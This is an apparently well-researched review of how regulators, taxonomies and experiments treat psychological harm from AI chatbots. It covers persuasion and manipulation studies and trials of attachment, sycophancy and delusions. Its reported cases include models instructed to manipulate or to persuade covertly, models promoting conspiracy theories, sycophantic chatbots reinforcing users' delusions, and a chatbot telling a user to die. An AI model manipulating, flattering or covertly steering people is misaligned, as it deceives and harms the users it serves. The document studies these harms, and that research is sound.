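Article 5 of the AI Act applies to products and to systems of any size. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A related ban covers systems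 that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Under the Act's recitals, damage to psychological health can count as significant harm.

A provider can break the first rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, if its system has that effect. This matters for chatbots that a company has trained to keep people talking. If a companion chatbot pleaded with a lonely user not to log off, and the user stayed night after night until their health suffered, a regulator could reasonably argue that the provider had broken the rule. But the rule applies only when a system changes someone's decision, so it would not cover a system that upsets people without changing what they do, like the Gemini chatbot when it told a user to die.

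The Act also defines a "serious incident" much more broadly than California's law does. The definition includes the death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health, whether the AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Code specifies that health may be mental or physical, and gives signatories up to 15 days to report serious harm to either.

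If a model's involvement led to one user's psychotic episode, the company could have to report it under the EU rule, but California's law might not require a report even after a thousand such episodes. The EU rule still depends on the company learning of the episode and accepting that its model played a part, which is difficult with an illness that has many causes. These reports also arrive after the harm. Regulators could use them to see that a problem is growing, but the reports don't by themselves stop a release.

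### Chatbot laws in the American states

American legislators have been far more willing to regulate emotional harm from chatbots than from frontier models. New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line, and to make clear that the companion is not human. California's law, SB 243, adds protections for children, including a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports would give the state a regular count of one kind of distress, which no frontier law provides.

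Since January 2026, a chatbot provider in New Hampshire may be liable for endangering a child if its system knowingly encourages self-harm, violence, drug use or sexually explicit activity, and those affected can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* tracks legislation in other states. Washington enacted a law to protect minors in 2026. Both chambers in Tennessee passed a bill that would make it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative, which is unusual because it would regulate training and not just the finished product. Virginia's senate passed a bill against emotional dependence that would cover users of all ages, but the legislature carried it over to 2027. In Utah, a companion chatbot bill passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, KSL reported.

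Another 2026 California bill would define "covered harm" from companion chatbots to include "severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological or emotional harm to a child, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A separate bill, SB 1119, proposed yearly assessments of the risks that a companion chatbot's design poses to children, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Annual risk assessments are also a standard part of frontier frameworks, so the two kinds of law are starting to use similar methods even where they address different harms.

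These laws regulate a chatbot's everyday behaviour, so they address emotional reliance much better than deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to harass thousands of strangers does not need a companion app, and a rule about break reminders will not hinder them. Most of these laws also do not require developers to test a new model before it appears in dozens of products.

### China and the United Kingdom

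In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. The draft went well beyond the American laws. Providers would have to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and step in, with a human taking over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. They would also have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. A service would need a security assessment once it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, regardless of the underlying model's ability. Counting users is sensible for a harm that grows with the number of people exposed, though monitoring everyone's emotions has obvious drawbacks for privacy.

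Section 234 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological harm", without ranking one above the other. It also covers harm from the way content spreads, for instance when many people send messages to the same person. This fits a harassment campaign, even one in which no single message would be alarming alone.

The Act's main duties have been in force since 2025. Services must deal with illegal content and protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A further category covers content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number" of children in the UK. This legal test combines severity with the number of people affected, and it includes psychological harm. Parliament gave no figure for "appreciable" and left companies and Ofcom, the regulator, to interpret it. In contrast to SB 53, the Act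 shows that a legislature can include this kind of harm without first settling on a number.

Fearnley and colleagues use the history of social media in the same way, arguing that concern about users' psychological health helped to bring about new rules for online platforms and that this is a precedent for including such harm in AI safety assessments. The precedent is only partial, because Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and services where people share content with each other, so a private conversation between one person and a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would still leave out a great deal of psychological harm, since a conversation that deepens someone's loneliness is not illegal.

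### What the taxonomies do with psychological harm

Researchers have also tried to list and sort the harms of AI, often so that developers and regulators can use the lists as checklists. Researchers at Google and its sister company DeepMind published two early examples, *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) and *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023), which reviews earlier work. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which began in 2024 with 777 entries, combines dozens of such lists into one database. CSET and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have developed schemes for recording AI incidents.

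| Scheme | Where psychological harm belongs | Is severity weighted? |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Under toxic language, and under harms from interacting with chatbots | No |
| Shelby and colleagues | Under interpersonal harm, as reduced health and wellbeing | No |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Under toxic content, targeted manipulation and overreliance | No |
| CSET | Mostly under intangible harm | No, but it separates actual from possible harm |
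| OECD | Under harm to health | Yes, in steps from incident to disaster |

All of these taxonomies can include psychological harm, but they rarely list it as a separate category. This is because most taxonomists sort harms by cause or by the relationship in which they occur, and distress can have many different causes. Fearnley and colleagues note, for example, that Shelby and colleagues' interpersonal category also contains privacy violations and loss of agency. Someone could apply any of the first three schemes carefully, assign toxic content to one team and overreliance to another, and never add up how much suffering the product causes.

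CSET's division has a different drawback, which is that readers can easily take "intangible" to mean "minor". It reserves "tangible" for harm that people can observe and verify, such as injury or financial loss. This is a fair description of what is easy to record. For example, a suicide would count as tangible, but the months of despair before it would not.

The lack of weighting is a more serious problem for anyone writing a framework. A list in which an offensive caption and a suicide are each one entry may help a company avoid overlooking a harm, but the company can't use it to decide where to set a threshold. Counting how many taxonomies mention a harm doesn't help either, since that measures how much attention researchers have given it.

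The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) comes nearer to defining mass psychological harm than anything in the frontier laws. It classes an incident as serious if it involves a death or serious harm to health, among other criteria. A serious incident becomes a "disaster" if it disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope. A disaster can be a single event or a series, and its effects can be widespread and long-lasting. If chatbots sent so many people into crisis that mental-health services could not treat them, that could reasonably count. But the definition gives no numbers and depends on local resources, so the same amount of illness might be a disaster in only some countries.

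### How government scientists classify it

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. According to Fearnley and colleagues, the institute counted "future societal harms" as relevant to safety and mentioned AI systems' psychological impacts and capacity for manipulation. It has since run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit also included societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control, but its examples were bias, fairness and disruption to jobs.

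The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 covers non-physical harm in several sections. Bengio and colleagues put manipulation under malicious use, together with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They discuss AI companions in a section on human autonomy, under "systemic risks", which also include effects on the labour market. They cover blackmail and fake intimate images in a separate section on criminal activity.

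They summarize the evidence on both subjects cautiously. In experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but real-world manipulation was not yet widespread when they wrote. Companion apps had tens of millions of users, and a small share of them showed signs of increased loneliness and reduced social contact.

Bengio and colleagues note that they use "systemic" differently from EU law. For them, a systemic risk is one that results from the widespread use of AI across society. Under the AI Act, classing a risk as systemic brings it within the duties of the company that makes the model. The report makes no policy recommendations, though a reader who confused the two meanings might think it calls for developers to assess emotional dependence before release.

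Its choice of subjects is still informative, because the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI, but kept AI companions. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Most of the American chatbot bills resolve this dilemma by acting early for children and leaving adults until later.

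## How well can AI manipulate people, and how is it tested?

In text conversations with paid participants, the best AI models now change political opinions more than champion debaters can. Most of that change fades within months, and a chatbot that slips its arguments into everyday conversations has very little effect. These findings come from large randomised experiments, which give unusually firm evidence about influence but were not designed to test whether anyone suffered.

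### How a manipulation test runs

Most tests follow a similar sequence. Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people is a good example, because Akbulut and colleagues published their procedure in detail:

1. The researchers recruit volunteers through crowd-working websites.
2. Each participant gives a starting opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they support a policy.
3. The researchers assign participants at random to an AI or to a control group. People in the AI groups exchange at least five messages each way with a model that argues for one side. The control group reads cards that favour one side.
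4. Participants give their opinion again.
5. They then decide whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.
6. The researchers reveal what the study was about in a video and a written explanation, and participants take a compulsory quiz to check that they have understood.

The petition's sponsors, the investment funds and the dietary supplements in this study were all fictional. In the policy task, participants could not leave the browser window, because a quick search would have exposed the charities as fake.

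Random assignment means that the groups should differ only by chance and by what they saw, so the researchers can attribute a large enough difference to the AI. They express it as an odds ratio:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the share of the AI group who changed their minds and p₀ the share of the control group. A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. If 30% of the AI group and 20% of the card readers changed their minds, the ratio would be about 1.7.

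The ratio's meaning depends on the control group. In Google DeepMind's study, the people who read cards also saw slanted material, so a ratio above 1 shows that a conversation with the model has more effect than a slanted text. It does not show whether the model is better at persuasion than a skilled person, which most people would want to know about a new danger. Researchers need human persuaders to test that.

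### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, run for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

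The human persuaders included elite debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people, and the best could win £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers recruited some of the ordinary people at random and others from among the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

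| Human persuaders | Opinion shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

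Speed explains most of the AI's lead. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, and they still finished 4.1 points behind. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

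A larger study by Hackenburg and several of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), had already identified factual claims as the main source of AI's persuasiveness. It involved about 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring messages to the individual and using a bigger model mattered less than how the researchers trained and instructed the model. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on a company's most capable models, so they could miss a less capable model that someone has trained to persuade.

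Supplying true facts is largely rational persuasion, but in the 2026 experiments the total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied. A model could therefore mislead people just by making many claims, without frightening or flattering them, and they might come away feeling well informed.

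The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate to the charity from their £1 bonuses. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. Participants gave real money, but giving pennies to a well-known charity is very different from handing savings to a fraudster.

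### Do manipulative tactics work?

The British experiments mostly tested argument. Google DeepMind's study is more informative about manipulation itself, because one version of the model was told to manipulate, while the other was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone. A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises, invented urgency and disparaging outsiders.

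This design separates propensity from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. The results for efficacy varied a great deal by subject:

- In finance, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and more people staked their bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen.
- On public policy, both changed more minds and won more signatures for petitions, but not significantly more donations.
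- On health, neither version had a significant effect on behaviour. The version with only a hidden goal was even worse than the cards at strengthening the beliefs people already held.

The researchers suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical topics may have made it duller to talk to. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other consumers. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that results from American participants hold everywhere.

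Using more manipulative tactics helped in a few cases, such as changing minds about supplements, but often made no significant difference. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to come round to the model's view when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. Still, they expose a problem with using manipulation tests to detect psychological harm. A model that frightens people without persuading them would score low on efficacy, which would reassure a company that looked only at that measure.

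A model's propensity to manipulate is also hard to sum up in one figure. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to tasks that a model carries out alone. They ranked the models in each setting by how often each one manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship, so the model that manipulates least in negotiations could easily be among those that manipulate most in another setting.

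Some researchers test only whether a model will agree to try to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, describes tests from August 2025 in which four leading models tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories almost every time. They tried less often when the topic was plainly harmful. FAR.AI later found that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini models had got worse. These tests are easy to repeat because they need no human participants, but without participants they can't show whether the attempts would work.

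### How Google turns results into a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company decides whether a model has reached its threshold for manipulation.

Google's researchers first identified the harms that could result from manipulation, which they said could be economic, physical, psychological or societal. They set aside the harm of being manipulated in itself. They then chose high-stakes subjects to test and ran an experiment with 610 people in Britain. In the AI condition, 421 people talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards. The researchers recorded changes in participants' opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition.

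In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but it had no significant advantage over the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored far below the alert threshold, which Google uses as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Google said it would keep monitoring this, but it relied mainly on efficacy because its threshold concerns what a model can bring about. It concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other danger and was acceptable to release.

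The verdict is plausible, since a model that barely improves on its predecessor is unlikely to cause a new kind of disaster, but the reasoning has gaps. The report gives no figure for the alert threshold, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came to it. A comparison with the previous model can also miss slow progress, because several improvements that are each too small to detect among 610 people could add up to a large one. And Google did not measure psychological harm, although it counts such harm among the possible results of manipulation.

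Google's cybersecurity test of the same model was more demanding. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it past the alert threshold. Google then gave it 13 challenges that were more realistic, and it completed none of them from start to finish. That gave Google a clear reason to say the model was still below the critical level. The manipulation test had no harder second stage, and designing one without putting participants at risk would be difficult.

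Google has continued to assess manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to it, including a section on independent external testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation. xAI also tests for harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks in the assessment of abilities that people could misuse, although the company's 2025 framework had no threshold for it.

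### What government evaluators test

Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has published the most substantial experiments on how AI influences people. Its work with Oxford covers how AI compares with experts, what makes it persuasive, and whether people act on what it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by several of the same researchers, in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions and donate money. The AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and conversations with a lot of information did less to prompt political action. An evaluator who measured only opinions could therefore misjudge which model was more dangerous.

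The institute's persuasion experiments deal with politics and charity. They show what commercial models can do in general and how that ability is growing, but their results don't determine whether a company may release a particular model. They measure influence rather than distress, as do the Shanghai AI Laboratory's persuasion tests. A government would learn little from either programme about whether a new model would harm its citizens' mental health.

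### From a changed opinion to large-scale harm

A 13-point shift in opinion would be enormous if it lasted and reached a whole population, but most of it faded within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the British researchers asked their participants about the same policies again, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Some influence from a single 14-minute chat did last, which is remarkable, but anyone who wanted to change a country's views would have to keep talking to people.

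An AI company might seem well placed to do that, because its users come back every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility. They built a working chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups:

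- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- 1,106 people had an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7.

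One reason for the small effect was that the chatbot seldom got its chance. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never came across the subject. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics to the service halfway through. Velez and colleagues estimated what the campaign did to the people it reached by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument:

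0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who were likely to hear the argument more often were no more persuaded than the rest.

Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason not to try this. A more determined company could give its chatbot stronger instructions or train its model to persuade, and Velez and colleagues concede that they deliberately kept their own instructions restrained. But they picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so persuasion about abortion or immigration would probably be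 harder.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics with a few hidden instructions. It is less informative about other kinds of manipulation. A fraudster can bring up the subject directly, write to a million strangers and concentrate on the few who reply. An average across all users would also hide serious damage to a few of them. If one person in a thousand lost their savings or had a breakdown, the group's average opinion would hardly change.

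Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that superhuman persuasion should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it, but that there is no evidence of it. Lack of use probably doesn't explain this, because campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly do use AI to hold text conversations with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. But an effect of a percentage point or two would be hard to detect in an election result and could still decide a close race. The lack of visible effects is therefore strong evidence against claims that AI already controls public opinion, but only weak evidence against smaller effects.

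In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the AI much worse at promoting the theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

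These results are encouraging because both remedies require few resources. But a correction, like the covert chatbot, has to reach people first, and few people look for arguments against what they have just come to believe. Participants whom the AI had misled found it more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those it had told the truth, so they had little reason to suspect that they needed correcting.

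### Consent and the limits of testing

Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low to avoid doing real harm, and an ethics committee chaired by independent academics reviewed their plans. Low stakes are a necessary precaution, but they make the results harder to apply outside the laboratory. People risking a small bonus may be more careless than people risking their savings, or less emotionally involved and so harder to frighten.

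Consent creates a similar difficulty. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on their guard, whereas victims of real manipulation get no warning. Volunteers for online studies may also differ from the people most at risk, and a responsible researcher would hesitate to recruit someone in a mental-health crisis to see whether a chatbot could make it worse.

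The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share its transcripts with third parties, apart from a few examples, because they contain personal details and because a record of which conversations changed people's minds could be used to train a more persuasive model. Outside researchers can check the statistics from these experiments, but they can't read most of the conversations for signs that a participant became upset.

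According to King, Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study voice, images and video. Akbulut and colleagues say mental health, companionship and romance may also need testing. Manipulating people on these subjects would be more likely to cause lasting distress than steering them towards a bad dietary supplement, and much harder to justify in an experiment.

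## What harm has been found in people who use chatbots?

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions chatbots reinforced, and some families blame ChatGPT for a suicide. Nobody yet knows how often a chatbot causes such harm. Randomised trials can establish causes, and the main ones from 2025 and 2026 found small effects on loneliness and attachment but hardly any on mental health in general. These trials also had far too few participants to detect an illness that affects one user in a thousand.

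### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. In a given week, it detected possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15%. A further estimate, also 0.15%, was for users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis, converts the figures for psychosis and suicide into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time:

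0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

The arithmetic is correct, and it gives 1.2 million for attachment too. Adding the three totals would count users who show more than one kind of sign more than once.

OpenAI's software flagged these people's conversations, but they have not been diagnosed, and the company acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms because the conditions are so rare. If 0.05% of users were psychotic or manic, and the software caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.075% of users. Two in five of those would be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low, since people can hide their symptoms and a weekly figure leaves out anyone who falls ill in another week.

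Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal if chatbots did not exist, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. What matters for a safety framework is the difference:

extra cases = (rate among users − rate among the same people without chatbots) × number of users.

To investigate whether chatbots cause illness, researchers can compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, assign people at random to use one or not, or check whether illness rises after a company changes its model. OpenAI's estimates include no such comparison, so they are compatible with ChatGPT causing no psychosis, or even preventing some. But if it caused one in a hundred of the 560,000 cases, that would be 5,600 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if psychosis counts as a grave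 injury.

### Trials of attachment and loneliness

Many people use chatbots for emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report a similar share, 31%, among regular users.

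In one of the first long trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. The differences between groups were tiny. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice, on a scale from 1 to 4.

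Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone who had a bad month during the trial might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

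Kirk's group, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. They used a steering vector, a way of changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal calculations:

h′ = h + λv,

where h is the model's internal state, v a direction associated with seeking a relationship, and λ the dose, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal). The 2,028 adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only a single conversation.

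People who talked to the warmer models felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They found these models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging after a month. Attachment was strongest at a warmth dose of around 0.5, and fell again when the model became too effusive. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like one with a dose of 0.28. In tests of 100 models, newer ones were increasingly warm, so companies may be moving towards the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

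Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They expressed the result as a "number needed to harm":

NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of people who show the pattern with and without the exposure. For warm models compared with cold ones it was 23, so for every 23 people who used a warm model, one more showed the pattern. The word "harm" is a little strong here, because the warm models had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. The trial shows that a developer can increase attachment, but a month of short conversations did no measurable damage to people's wellbeing or relationships, so the result falls short of emotional reliance.

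The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations worse on emotional health than people who discussed politics. The researchers suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, because the politics group seemed to improve while the personal group stayed about the same as people who had only one conversation. The comparison with that last group was not randomized, so it is only suggestive.

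### Do chatbots replace other people?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophantic chatbots, which agree with users too readily, affect users' relationships. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no AI. Those with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think satisfaction was lower because the sycophantic model made users feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

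In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three models and choose one to continue with, and 55% picked the sycophantic one. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate preferences could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning any harm.

The most direct test of ordinary use is a trial in which people stopped using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was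 0.16 standard deviations.

Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, so attachment is unlikely to explain the result. Some said that while they were without it, they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot could therefore make people slightly lonelier just by being useful enough to replace these conversations, and a test for emotional reliance would not detect this.

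One reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for this. People who used ChatGPT for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, even though the MIT trial linked heavy use to loneliness. Zhao and colleagues also found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider wellbeing.

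The evidence on companion apps is less favourable but also weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained use for companionship to lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with other people. Between the two surveys, however, the researchers changed their question about why people used the app. The link may also arise because people whose friendships are failing are more likely to keep using it.

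Some chatbots appear to help a little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial among American students in which loneliness fell slightly faster over six weeks among people with a wellbeing app than among those without it. The app users also felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging. The effects were only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute experiment with 2,302 people. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, said they followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve.

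These experiments provide very little evidence about severe illness. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 1,000 participants would include fewer than one such person on average. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group. The lack of severe harm in the trials is therefore to be expected even if chatbots sometimes cause it.

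### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

Psychiatrists have had to rely on individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection cited here, analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. The most common belief was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, more than half mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, a sixth mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide.

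Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Only 9% of reports from others mentioned one, but their form had no question about it. The overall figure of 32% may therefore be too low, and it doesn't show that chatbots are making healthy people ill.

Where people gave a date, most said the trouble began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and it also introduced memory across conversations that month. If the update caused a wave of delusions, a test before release might have prevented it. But other explanations are at least as likely. More people were using chatbots, and the support group only began collecting these reports in August 2025, when cases from the previous few months would have been easiest to remember. Morrin and colleagues regard the reports as an early warning and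 say the reports can't show how common the problem is or what caused it.

Danish researchers used medical records instead of recruiting volunteers. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 people, according to PsyPost. Two of the researchers read the notes and concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening a delusion. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls this "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, because doctors record chatbot use only if they hear about it. He also stresses that the records don't prove cause, and some patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms. So 38 is a minimum for apparent harm in the records, but the number of patients chatbots actually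 harmed could be higher or lower.

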